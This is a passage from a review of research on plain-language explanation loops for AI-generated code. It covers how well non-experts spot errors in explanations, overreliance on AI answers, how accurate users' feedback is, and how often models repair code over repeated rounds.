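A complete explanation supplies details that a shorter one leaves out, but a user who skims it may still miss an error it reveals. Most participants in the plain-chat study asked the model to explain everything, yet in the interviews afterwards, five of the ten said that the explanations were too long or complex.

A clearer explanation can still leave out part of what the code does. Yan and colleagues compared explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of a function that measures how deeply a dictionary (a Python structure that stores values under names) is nested. They found GPT-4's easier to understand because it first explained what "depth" means. But it was also about a third longer and, unlike GPT-3.5's, didn't state what the function returns for something that isn't a dictionary.

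Luo and colleagues describe the same conflict between staying faithful to the code and suiting the reader. An explanation adapted to someone's background can be less faithful to what the code does, and one that follows the code closely may be too technical. Their method generates one explanation for each purpose and joins them, which gives the reader more to read.

Yuan and colleagues keep the full English version of the code but direct the user to parts of it. A language model compares this version with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and writes a question for the user about each. The rest stays folded unless the user opens it. For most of the visible bugs in their study, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to judge the error, which suggests that users don't need to read everything if the system shows them the relevant lines.

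With GPT-5.4, the system asked an average of about nine questions per program on general programming tasks. On finance programs of roughly 300 lines, it asked 86. About 55% of those questions led to a change in the code, so many were worth asking, but few people would answer 86 questions with equal care. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average fell to about 12, and the system caught fewer mismatches. An error that the model does not highlight is still somewhere in the text, but the user has little reason to look for it.

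## How well non-experts spot errors in explanations

Users can miss an error even when an explanation reveals it. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this most directly in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They gave people accurate explanations of flawed data analyses, asked them to list the shortcomings, and counted how many people found each one.

### Business users looking for mistakes

The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. They read answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, had written and run the code and described its methods and results. Virk and Liu hid the code and edited the descriptions wherever they were incomplete or did not match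 the code. This removed most of the problems with the explanations themselves, so the study comes close to measuring only how well readers spot errors.

A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the model often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it. The three who did best would receive a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Most could expect to miss the bonus, so it was a weaker incentive than a payment for each flaw, but people who use a chatbot at work rarely get even that much encouragement to check.

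Some of the flaws required knowledge of statistics, and others did not:

| Question | Flaw in the answer | Knowledge that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model best predicts sales? | It reports accuracy as a number that is hard to interpret | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| How can the company maximise sales? | It treats competitors' online impressions as something the company can adjust | Marketing |
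| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tests only $1,000 | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| What drives growth that lasts several weeks? | It relates sales only to marketing in the same week | Statistics |
| Why do sales suddenly peak on certain dates? | It ignores holidays | Marketing |

Participants did not find any of the flaws consistently. Only one noticed many of them, and everyone missed some that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they would lead directly to a poor decision. Five of the ten participants noticed that the model had tested a single price even though the question gave a price range, but most missed the flaw involving holidays.

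Nobody objected that the model had searched for the highest sales only within the range of past spending. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw that critical thinking would reveal, but a statistician might defend the choice, because predictions from 27 weeks of data are unreliable outside that range.

The question about predicting sales shows why an accurate explanation may not be enough. The model reported its accuracy as a mean squared error of about 134 million, which it correctly defined as the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. To interpret this, a reader would have to take the square root, which gives a typical error of roughly 11,600, and compare that with sales in a normal week. One marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies in the method. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results" and wanted to see data or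 a chart.

Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Nearly three quarters of the flaws participants found involved technical content, so they could criticise an unfamiliar method, though not reliably. Some criticisms were mistaken. One participant, for example, wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for building it. Every answer contained at least one flaw, so the study does not show how often people would reject a sound analysis.

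In Yan and colleagues' sample, about half of the explanations for wrong SQL queries revealed the error. If half of all readers noticed it, as happened with the single price, only about a quarter of errors would be caught in the first round. This estimate is only an illustration because the tasks are so different, and it may be too high, since Virk and Liu considered the single price a relatively obvious flaw.

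### Why missing steps are harder to see

Participants noticed mistakes stated in the explanation more often than they noticed things the model had left out. For instance, when the model prepared the data for predicting sales, nobody named a variable it should have added.

When an explanation states a mistake, the reader can compare two pieces of text. The explanation mentions $1,000, but the question mentions a range from $800 to $1,200. There is no such mismatch when the model leaves out holidays. The reader has to think of the possible causes of a sales peak and check whether the explanation covers each one. A marketing professional knows that holidays affect sales, but has to remember this while reading about correlations and statistical models. Virk and Liu attribute many of the misses to this difficulty in applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting.

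An omission should be easier to spot when the user asked for the missing item. If the query about left-handed tennis winners had dropped the handedness condition, the word "left-handed" would be missing from the restated question. Participants in Virk and Liu's study had no such clue, because the question about sales peaks didn't mention holidays.

In a second survey, 18 new participants tried two remedies. One was to divide the explanation into clearly labelled steps. The other added two alternatives to each step, such as a different measure of accuracy. Each participant read four answers in each format, so nine people saw each version. For the pricing flaw, the results were:

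| Format | Readers who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Plain text (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Breaking up the text seems to have made the single price easier to see, and the alternatives may then have made it harder to see. But the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance (an exact test comparing 8 of 9 with 4 of 9 gives a p value of about 0.13). The model also wrote new answers for the second survey, so the layout wasn't the only thing that changed. This was the only flaw for which clear steps made a substantial difference.

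The alternatives often made little difference, even when they pointed directly at a shortcoming, and two participants described them as too technical. But on four of the eight tasks, readers who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. For three of those four tasks, the example flaw that Virk and Liu give is an omission, such as ignoring holidays. Seeing another way to do a step may lead people to ask what else is missing. The evidence for this is thin, because the flaws that readers found were not the ones the alternatives addressed.

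Some participants recognised the better alternatives and others did not. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

### What beginners assume about code

Readers can also make mistakes by assuming the code does what it is supposed to do. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* with 32 university students who had taken one introductory Python course. Each student completed five tasks, for a total of 160. In each, they first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a program written for the same problem by Code Llama, an earlier Meta model, and predicted what it would actually return. Half of the programs were wrong.

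Students predicted all three outputs correctly for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. They did significantly worse on faulty programs than on correct ones. In 55 of the 160 tasks, they understood what the program should do but not what it did.

One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god", "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog", "cat". The code even included the comment "reverse the words again". A student who assumed that the program worked would still answer "god", "tac".

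Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same wrong answer for the program as for the description at least once. Only three said they had assumed the code was correct. Zi and colleagues had reminded students that the code might contain bugs, and they attribute the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces. Another possible reason is that more than half of the students came across Python features they did not know, and someone who cannot follow a program may reasonably guess that it does what the description asks. The answers alone don't show whether students trusted the code too much or made a sensible guess.

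The 32.5% doesn't measure how often beginners spot errors, because predicting an exact output is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Half of the students reported recognising a faulty program without being able to work out what it would return. The students were also reading code rather than explanations. Some of the programs had comments, which were the closest thing to an explanation, but these made no detectable difference to success.

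The result for the descriptions is more relevant to an explanation loop. Each description explained a function in ordinary language and included an example, yet the students worked out all three outputs only about three times in five. Other students had written the descriptions, and some participants found them unclear. Participants who had not spoken English in childhood got 68% of individual predictions right, compared with 82% or more for those who had. A plain-language explanation in English may therefore be harder to check for many of the people it is supposed to help.

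### Summaries people skip and messages they like

Two studies released in August 2026 looked at how people respond to explanations while trying to get a program working. In the first, *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, most of them data journalists, to write JavaScript programs that reproduced maps from *The Washington Post*. Half had little experience with JavaScript.

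Only nine of the 18 participants finished within half an hour using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran GPT-5 in this study. Over half at some point received code that produced no map. Copilot sometimes added a summary of its edits and step-by-step debugging instructions, but participants largely ignored them. Ziegler and colleagues observed this but did not count how often it happened. The observation also concerns programs that showed nothing on the screen, and a list of recent edits may be of little use to someone who can't tell which edit caused the failure.

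When a map did appear, people judged the program mainly by how the map looked. One data journalist with 15 years of JavaScript experience asked the researchers' mapping tool, which accepted both written requests and menu changes, for a map coloured by the Democratic lead in each area. GPT-5 coloured it by total votes instead, and the journalist did not notice because the map looked plausible.

The tool's settings panel sometimes helped where the map did not. A participant with little programming experience asked the tool to group election results in increments of 0.25, then saw in the panel that the model had switched to a method called "Equal Interval". The panel shows the program's actual settings, so unlike a model-written summary, it cannot misdescribe them. The experienced journalist had the same panel, but users still have to look at the right setting.

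The other study, *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026), tested whether clearer error messages help people fix code. Its 103 participants had some Python experience, and each received a short program with one fault. They saw Python's standard error message, a short practical rewrite by a language model, or a longer rewrite that explained the likely cause. They had three attempts to repair the code by hand.

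| Group | Standard message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled (38 people) | 46% fixed | 54% | 42% |
| More skilled (65 people) | 68% fixed | 82% | 90% |

Participants rated the short rewrites as clearer and less mentally demanding than the standard messages, but neither rewrite significantly improved repair. Each percentage for the less skilled participants comes from 12 or 13 people, so the differences amount to one or two people. The gain among the more skilled could be real, but the sample was too small to confirm it. A high clarity rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps people make repairs, although the study doesn't show that clear explanations are useless.

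Python's standard message pointed to the wrong line in the program that people found hardest, while the rewrites identified the right one. Five of the six skilled participants who saw the short rewrite fixed that program, compared with two of the six who saw the standard message. None of the three less skilled participants who saw the short rewrite fixed it. These groups are tiny, but the results fit the idea that people need some skill to act on a better explanation.

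Users of an explanation loop can leave the repair to the model, but often no error message tells them that something is wrong.

### Whether explanations make people too trusting

Explanations might persuade people to accept wrong answers. Researchers call this acceptance overreliance, and they disagree about whether explanations increase or reduce it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer each time. On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate. When the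 system also highlighted the words behind its answer, they were 88% accurate.

The averages were similar because explanations had two opposite effects. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so accuracy rose when the AI was correct and fell when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they used AI systems much more accurate than their users. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone, the AI was 87%, and the two together reached 75%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if they never catch a mistake. A fair test requires people and the AI to be about equally accurate.

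The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, the highlighted words improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this with mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time picked one of four exits, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the exit was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall.

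The highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this overreliance in the largest ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help, but in a maze of 50 squares by 50, checking whether the line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. In further experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand, and that people relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy. They argue that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

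This can account for most of Bansal and colleagues' results. Checking the highlighted words in a review takes about as much effort as judging the review, so readers gain little from checking. Only 2% of the people who answered the law-school questions said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a language model. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided links to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The result for contradictions is less certain, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately. Still, the study suggests that explanations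 can help readers avoid relying on wrong answers when they contain a noticeable flaw or lead to outside evidence.

Participants who saw an explanation were also more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. In an explanation loop, users might therefore go through fewer rounds of correction. Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers by default because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer answers.

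None of these three experiments involved code. Non-experts can't write the program themselves, so almost any explanation they can read makes checking it easier than writing it. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, explanations should therefore make these users less likely to accept wrong code. But in the mazes, every explanation of a wrong answer showed the error, and people could recognise it without special knowledge. If an explanation of code leaves out the error, it only gives the reader another reason to accept the program.

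How easily readers can check an explanation also depends on its form. Comparing a restated question with the original takes a few seconds and no knowledge of SQL, so it resembles the conditions in the large mazes. Checking a page about statistical methods is much harder. Virk and Liu's participants missed mistakes even though they were looking for them, so greater motivation may not help readers who don't know what to look for.

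To find out which effect is stronger for code, an experiment would need to show non-experts the same wrong programs with and without explanations and count how many they accept. It would also need to include correct programs, because explanations that made people reject everything would otherwise appear to help them spot errors.

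## What users tell the model, and how accurate it is

After spotting an error, a user still has to tell the model what to change, which is a different skill. The clearest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' study of 120 beginners, who never had to find an error themselves.

### Knowing that the code is wrong

For each problem, a web page showed the students a function's name and a few inputs with the expected outputs. They described in words what the function should do, and OpenAI's Codex wrote the code. The page then ran the code and highlighted any failed tests. Students could read the code but not change it, so they had to edit their description or move on.

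The students eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of individual attempts worked. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26.

When an attempt failed, students mostly added detail. When they succeeded after more than one attempt, their final description was on average nine words longer than their first. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, students kept adding to a description even when starting again would have been better.

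Codex also made it hard to learn from a failed edit. In 70 of the 340 problems that students gave up on, it had returned the same faulty code after they changed the description. At other times it wrote a different function even though the description hadn't changed, which left one student wondering, "what do I change?" Students who saw a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than those who saw it at the start, although an hour or so is little time to improve.

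Many students came to believe that success depended on using technical words. When asked how the system worked, 46 of the 120 guessed that it looked up keywords. Nguyen and colleagues think the students were wrong about how the system worked but partly right that technical wording matters, because such models learn from code and documentation written by programmers.

Other evidence suggests that vocabulary matters less than content. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites an analysis of novices' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, which found that the information in a prompt predicted success best and that rewording without adding information rarely helped. Replacing a vague term with a precise one made little difference, but a wrong word could change the meaning. For example, writing "print" instead of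 "return" asks for a function that only displays a value rather than passing it back to the rest of the program.

The 57% figure comes from an older model, Codex, which treated every description as a new request, with no memory of earlier attempts. The students also had to work out each problem from examples. A current model would interpret more of their descriptions correctly, but it would still have to guess at anything they left out.

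### Forms of feedback

In one of the hard Python tasks in the IntelliExplain experiment, the function had to return "the last digit when factorial of a divides factorial of b". A number's factorial is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. If a is 3 and b is 4, the factorials are 6 and 24. Dividing 24 by 6 gives 4, so the function should return 4.

GPT-3.5's function never did the division. It took the last digits of the two factorials, 6 and 4, and returned the remainder of 6 divided by 4, which is 2. The explanation described these steps correctly, so a user could find the error by reading it. The table shows several ways to respond.

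| Form of feedback | What the user provides | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Divide b's factorial by a's, then return the last digit of the result | How to write this in code |
| Rephrased question | A new wording of the whole request | Which part of the code conflicts with it |
| Step-by-step recipe | Calculate both factorials, store them, divide, and return the remainder after dividing by 10 | Very little, if the recipe is right |
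| Input and output | For 3 and 4, the answer should be 4 | The general rule and the error |
| "Debug this" | The faulty code, pasted back | Everything |
| Multiple choice | An answer to a question the system asks | Little, if the question covers the error |
| Edit to the explanation | A corrected version of the sentence about the wrong step | How to rewrite the matching code |

Yan and colleagues collected the instruction, the rephrased question and the recipe from their participants. The other rows show how the remaining forms would apply to the same error.

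The participant's rephrased question introduced a new mistake. The participant asked for "the last digit of the factorial of number a" and added that this number divides the factorial of b. Read literally, the question now has the answer 6 when a is 3 and b is 4. The participant may have understood the problem and still sent the model a worse description than the original.

An instruction can also identify an error without supplying the correction. In another task, users had to count the countries where Spanish is the predominant language, but the model's query counted those where it is an official language. One participant replied that "official languages are not necessarily predominant." This rules out the model's interpretation, but the model still has to infer how to identify a predominant language from the data.

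### How accurate the feedback was

Yan and colleagues judged by hand whether each piece of feedback was correct about what the model should fix. In plain chat, 38.46% of the feedback on SQL and 42.22% of the feedback on Python was accurate. With the loop, accuracy was 14.37 percentage points higher for SQL and 21.64 points higher for Python.

The paper gives mostly percentages, but they fit the following counts of conversations:

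| Accurate feedback | SQL, chat | SQL, loop | Python, chat | Python, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 15 of 35 (43%) | 21 of 34 (62%) | 18 of 42 (43%) | 44 of 59 (75%) |
| Rephrased questions | 0 of 4 | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Step-by-step recipes | None given | 0 of 2 | None given | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Total | 15 of 39 (38%) | 28 of 53 (53%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | 53 of 83 (64%) |

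The chat totals leave out two forms of feedback that Yan and colleagues could not rate for accuracy. Participants pasted the code back for the model to debug in about a quarter of the SQL conversations and a fifth of the Python ones. In 15% of the Python conversations, they supplied a failed test with its expected output. Neither form specified what to change or often led to correct code. Nobody used either form in the loop, so the loop probably improved the usefulness of feedback more than the accuracy figures suggest.

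But the counts are small, so the 14-point gain for SQL has a margin of error of about ±20 points. The Python gain is slightly larger than its margin of error, but one or two good communicators among the ten users could account for much of it.

The type of explanation seems to have influenced the type of feedback. In SQL, where the loop showed users a restated question, the share of conversations with a rephrased question rose from 9% to 39%. Users who saw that the two questions differed often rephrased their own. Rephrasing was less accurate than giving an instruction, and it left the model to find the difference that the user had just spotted. A prompt such as "What should be different?" might have drawn out more instructions, though it would have helped less if people rephrased because they weren't sure what was wrong.

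Recipes appeared in 27% of the Python conversations, mostly from participants with some programming experience who felt able to solve the problem themselves. Only about a third of the recipes were accurate. A recipe requires the user to get every step right, including those the model had already got right.

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete, when it corrects one error and overlooks another. Among accurate instructions in plain chat, 60% of those for SQL and 27.78% of those for Python covered every error. In the loop, the figures were 71.43% and 72.73%. Multiplying these by the accuracy rates gives the share of all instructions that were both accurate and complete:

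| | Plain chat | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 26% | 44% |
| Python | 12% | 54% |

The improvement in Python is large, but the chat figure is based on only five complete instructions. The explanation may have helped by describing the whole program, whereas a participant in plain chat might focus on one confusing line. The loop group could also see which tests failed, and multiple failures could indicate more than one error.

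All the tasks began with wrong code, so the counts also show how often users tried to correct it. In SQL, participants gave feedback in 57% of tasks with the loop, only slightly more than the 52% in plain chat. In Python, they gave feedback in 97% of tasks with the loop and 66% in plain chat. Only the Python users had failed tests showing that the code was wrong. The loop's explanations therefore seem to have improved the content of SQL users' feedback more than they increased the chance that users would give any.

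Users of the loop gave accurate feedback in about 30% of the SQL tasks they attempted and 62% of the Python tasks. No correction in the loop succeeded without accurate feedback, so the success rates could not exceed these figures. The actual rates were close to those limits, at 22% for SQL and 52% for Python. In most of the failed SQL tasks, the model never received a correct account of what to fix.

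### Writing skill and programming knowledge

If so much depends on what users say, people who write clearly should get better software. Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Zurich who built small applications by vibe coding. The students used a purpose-built tool that ran Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025, and showed them the running application but not the code.

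Students explored a sample application, with no written specification to copy, and the tool told them how many of the application's features they had tried. They then had to reproduce one application, add a feature to another, and reproduce a third whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. A grader scored the results without knowing who had produced them. The average score was 0.45 out of 1, even though the students had a working example of what to build.

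To measure writing skill, the researchers had each student explain a technical concept to an educated non-expert in 300 to 450 words. They also gave separate tests of computer science and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly the writing and computer science scores correlated with the vibe coding score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Correlation | After controlling for reasoning |
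|---|---|---|
| Writing skill | 0.29 | 0.19 (p = 0.066) |
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 (p = 0.005) |

Writing skill alone accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. The link is no longer statistically significant once general reasoning is controlled for, and the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a moderate one. Good writers may do better partly because they reason well. Writing and computer science together account for about 21% of the variation.

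The quality of the prompts was more strongly linked to the results, at 0.48. An expert rated the prompts for coherence, clarity and a suitable level of complexity, without seeing the applications. Thorgeirsson and colleagues estimate that better prompts account for about half of the association between writing skill and performance. That is plausible, but the expert rated each student's whole sequence of prompts, so poor results may partly explain poor prompts if students grew frustrated when their applications kept going wrong.

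The result for computer science is more surprising, because nobody could read the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that students with more training may be better at dividing a program into parts or know more precise words for what they want. Students who used language models more often, however, did somewhat worse.

All 100 students had taken an introductory computer science course, had used language models for programming and had a high level of English. The study doesn't show how someone with no training would do. It does suggest that a non-expert who writes well still lacks something a programmer brings to the task, even when neither looks at any code.

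### Editing the explanation

Another approach is to rely less on the user's writing. In STEPS, a text-to-SQL system by Tian and colleagues, users edit the explanation directly. Each step of the explanation describes one clause of the query, so the system can identify which clause to change from the step the user edited.

For the tennis query, one step would read roughly "Keep the records where the tournament is WTA Championships, the winner's hand is L and the loser's hand is not L." The user deletes the last condition, and the system proceeds as follows:

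1. It compares the old and new wording of the step to find what changed.
2. If the edit only swaps a table name, column name or value, or adds or removes a column in the output, fixed rules make the same change in the SQL.
3. For anything else, such as the removal of a condition, a trained model writes a new clause from the edited sentence.
4. It puts the clauses back together and repairs any mismatch between them. If the new clause uses a table that the query didn't include, for example, a rule adds that table.

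The other clauses stay as they were. Users can also add or delete whole steps.

Tian and colleagues wrote a program that simulated a perfect user to find out how well this could work. It compared each clause with the correct query and replaced every wrong step with a description of the right one. On the Spider benchmark, the share of queries that matched the reference rose from 57.6% to 97.9%.

The 24 real users were correct on 85.81% of the tasks they completed, about 12 points below the simulated result. If skipped and unfinished tasks count as failures, their figure falls to 71%.

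Not all of this gap comes from human error:

- The participants worked against a time limit, and the simulation did not.
- The participants wrote their own initial questions, which may have produced worse first queries.
- The user study included more of the hardest tasks. This explains little, because the simulated figure falls only to about 97% if each level of difficulty counts equally.
- The simulated user wrote in a style that suited the system. Its corrections were rule-generated descriptions reworded by QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, and the researchers had used the same method to create training data for the model that writes the clauses.

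A loss of about ten points on completed tasks is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the effect of human mistakes, and some of that loss probably reflects the model's difficulty with ordinary people's wording. One common problem involved both. When several tables had a column of the same name, users often didn't specify which table they meant. They may have thought the instruction was clear, but the system couldn't identify the column from it.

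The ten participants who had never used SQL performed about as well as the ten who knew the basics and the four who were fluent, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. If the result holds, it is encouraging for non-experts, because technical knowledge usually helps people write an instruction from scratch.

*Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025) applied the same idea to Python. Its system, PInG, writes a comment above each statement in the code, and the user edits the comment that describes the wrong behaviour. The model then rewrites only the code from that statement onwards.

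In one example, a function should convert a number to binary and add up the binary digits. The number 150 is 10010110 in binary, so the sum should be 4. The faulty function adds 1, 5 and 0 to get 6. The comment on one line reads "Convert N to a string", and the user changes it to say that the line should convert N to binary and remove the prefix that Python adds. The user doesn't need to know which Python functions do this, but must recognise that the conversion belongs on this line.

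Twelve people tested the system on tasks of 16 to 51 lines. Ten solved their task with PInG, eight with GitHub Copilot and three with a tool that let them add instructions but not revise earlier ones. The two-person difference between PInG and Copilot could easily be chance. Participants took an average of 14.65 minutes with PInG and 16.37 with Copilot.

These participants were graduate students and professional developers, all with at least a year of Python experience. The two with the least experience were slightly slower with PInG than with Copilot. Di and Zhang suggest that novices may struggle to follow complex logic even in comments, but they acknowledge that two people are too few to tell.

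The comments were also less reliable than the explanations in STEPS, because a language model wrote them. In a sample of 385, 72% were fully correct, 12% left something out and 16% contained wrong information. A programmer can check a suspicious comment against the line of code below it, but a non-expert might try to fix a comment that misdescribes correct code, and the system would then rewrite that code.

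### Free text or fixed choices

Fixed choices are the easiest feedback to interpret, but they can't express most corrections. Tian and colleagues also tested their simulated user with MISP, which asks yes-or-no questions, and with DIY, which offers drop-down menus. Although every answer was correct, accuracy rose from 57.6% to only 64.4% with MISP and 64.7% with DIY. The simulated user could fix only about one wrong query in six, compared with 19 out of 20 in STEPS. Of 24 real users, 11 complained that DIY's menus restricted the changes they could make, and 12 found MISP's questions inefficient.

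Free text has no such limit, but the model has to find the error as well as interpret the correction. This was a serious obstacle for the systems of 2020 and 2021 and is a smaller one now. Even GPT-3.5 usually produced correct code in the loop when an instruction was accurate, so the argument for limiting what users can say is much weaker. But users often give inaccurate instructions, and a better model can't reliably tell when a confident instruction is wrong.

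Editing an explanation helps with that difficulty because the user starts from a sentence that is mostly right. Changing "state" to "area code" takes less skill than describing a query and is less likely to introduce a new mistake. But the user has to follow the order in which the program works. If the model misunderstood the request from the start, the user may need to change several steps, when one sentence in their own words would have been enough. And if the program lacks a step, there is no sentence to edit, so the user must notice that the step is missing and decide where to insert it.

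The size of the program also affects how easily users can correct it by editing an explanation. A query has only a few clauses, so a user can read them all before choosing one to change. Di and Zhang warn that commenting on every statement could make complex code look more overwhelming, and propose hiding comments by default or writing one for each block. In a whole application, a user who sees a wrong total on the screen can easily report it in free text, but would have trouble finding the sentence to edit.

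Comparing separate systems can't show which form of feedback works better, because their models and explanations also differ. The *Dango* experiment on data tables is a better test because every version used the same model. The editable explanation saved users about a minute, but they could still use the chat, so the result supports offering edits alongside free text, rather than instead of it. Users may also have saved some of that time because they read a list of steps instead of a summary.

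## How the model revises its code over repeated rounds

Once a user has described an error correctly, the model has to fix it without breaking the code that was right. GPT-3.5 usually managed this in the IntelliExplain study, where programs were short and the goal stayed the same. When users keep adding requests to a larger application, even models from 2026 stop following earlier rules and break features that worked.

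### What goes into a revision

IntelliExplain's model revises the code using only the latest version, the explanation of that code and the user's comment. An ordinary chatbot receives the whole conversation, including earlier versions of the code and earlier complaints. A coding agent can also read the project's files and run commands. A longer record may help the model follow a rule the user gave five messages ago, but it also contains every wrong attempt.

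In the tennis example, the user commented that the opponent's playing hand doesn't matter. The revision could turn out in four ways:

| Outcome | What the new query would do |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Drop the condition on the loser's hand and keep everything else |
| Partly fixed | Replace the condition with a weaker one, such as requiring that the loser's hand is on record |
| Ignored | Keep the condition, perhaps in different SQL |
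| Fixed with a regression | Drop the condition on the loser's hand, but also the one on the winner's |

A regression is a revision that breaks something that worked before. A careful reader would notice this one in the restated question, but Yan and colleagues learned from their interviews that some participants missed small changes from one explanation to the next, which led to wrong corrections. They suggest highlighting the differences between rounds.

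### How often accurate feedback led to correct code

The repair rate is the share of cases with accurate feedback in which the model then produces correct code. These are the rates for IntelliExplain and for plain chat, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Accurate feedback | SQL, chat | SQL, loop | Python, chat | Python, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9 of 15 (60%) | 17 of 21 (80.95%) | 17 of 18 (94.44%) | 39 of 44 (88.64%) |
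| Rephrased questions | None accurate | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Step-by-step recipes | None given | None accurate | None given | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The loop seems to have made SQL repairs more reliable and Python repairs slightly less so, but both differences could easily be due to chance. In Python, the model failed after an accurate instruction once in plain chat and five times in the loop. The loop still produced more than twice as many repairs because its users gave accurate instructions far more often.

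The rates are per conversation, so they don't show rounds in which the model ignored correct feedback. In one Python conversation, the participant correctly pointed out the error, but the model fixed the code only after the participant rephrased the comment. A less confident participant might have concluded that their first comment was wrong.

The published percentages also imply separate repair rates for complete and incomplete instructions:

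| Accurate instructions in the loop | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every error | 14 of 15 | 29 of 32 |
| Missed at least one error | 3 of 6 | 10 of 12 |

The model failed in only four cases after an accurate and complete instruction. Yan and colleagues suspect that the wording in those cases was slightly ambiguous or unlike the model's training text. They also noticed that when a request or comment was unclear, the model tended to guess instead of asking what the user meant.

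Yan and colleagues found that the model sometimes produced fully correct code even when the user's instructions were incomplete. This happened when the code needed a complete rewrite, and the model fixed errors the user hadn't mentioned. A rewrite could also damage a part that nobody had complained about, but the researchers did not count how often that happened.

In plain chat, giving the model a failed test and its expected output led to correct Python code only 12.5% of the time. Pasting the code back for the model to debug worked 30% of the time in Python and 11% in SQL.

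Newer models make better use of a failed test, but they still do better with an explanation of what it means. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models the same failure in two ways. One version gave the input, the expected output and the actual output, and the other stated the general rule the program had broken, such as that a sorted list must never decrease. On the hardest set of programming-contest problems, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 32.0% with the example and to 36.2% with the rule. They suggest that a rule leads the model to fix the cause, whereas an example may lead it to patch the code for that one case.

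Software wrote the feedback in that experiment, but a non-expert can often state a rule too. For the function that wrongly sorted an array before picking the kth element, a user could give the rule "keep the array in its original order" or the example "for 9, 4, 6, the first element should be 9." If users give an example, a short one is better. On easy contest problems, the shortest failing inputs raised success by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1.

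### Why later rounds help less

The first correction usually brings the largest gain. In a 2021 experiment, people helped a language model with 50 problems from MBPP, the collection that later supplied IntelliExplain's Python tasks. They could send up to four one-sentence hints per problem. The model solved 30% of the problems without help, 55% after one hint and just over 65% after four.

The first hint dealt with the easy problems, such as a missing import or a function that returned True instead of False, and left only the harder ones for the second. People's later hints were not necessarily worse.

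Better feedback raises the repair rate, but even expert feedback has limits. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 16 experienced programmers explained what was wrong with 40 faulty programs written by GPT-4. Two programmers explained each program's faults. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each programmer's explanation and 25 from each of two explanations it had written itself.

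| Source of feedback | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

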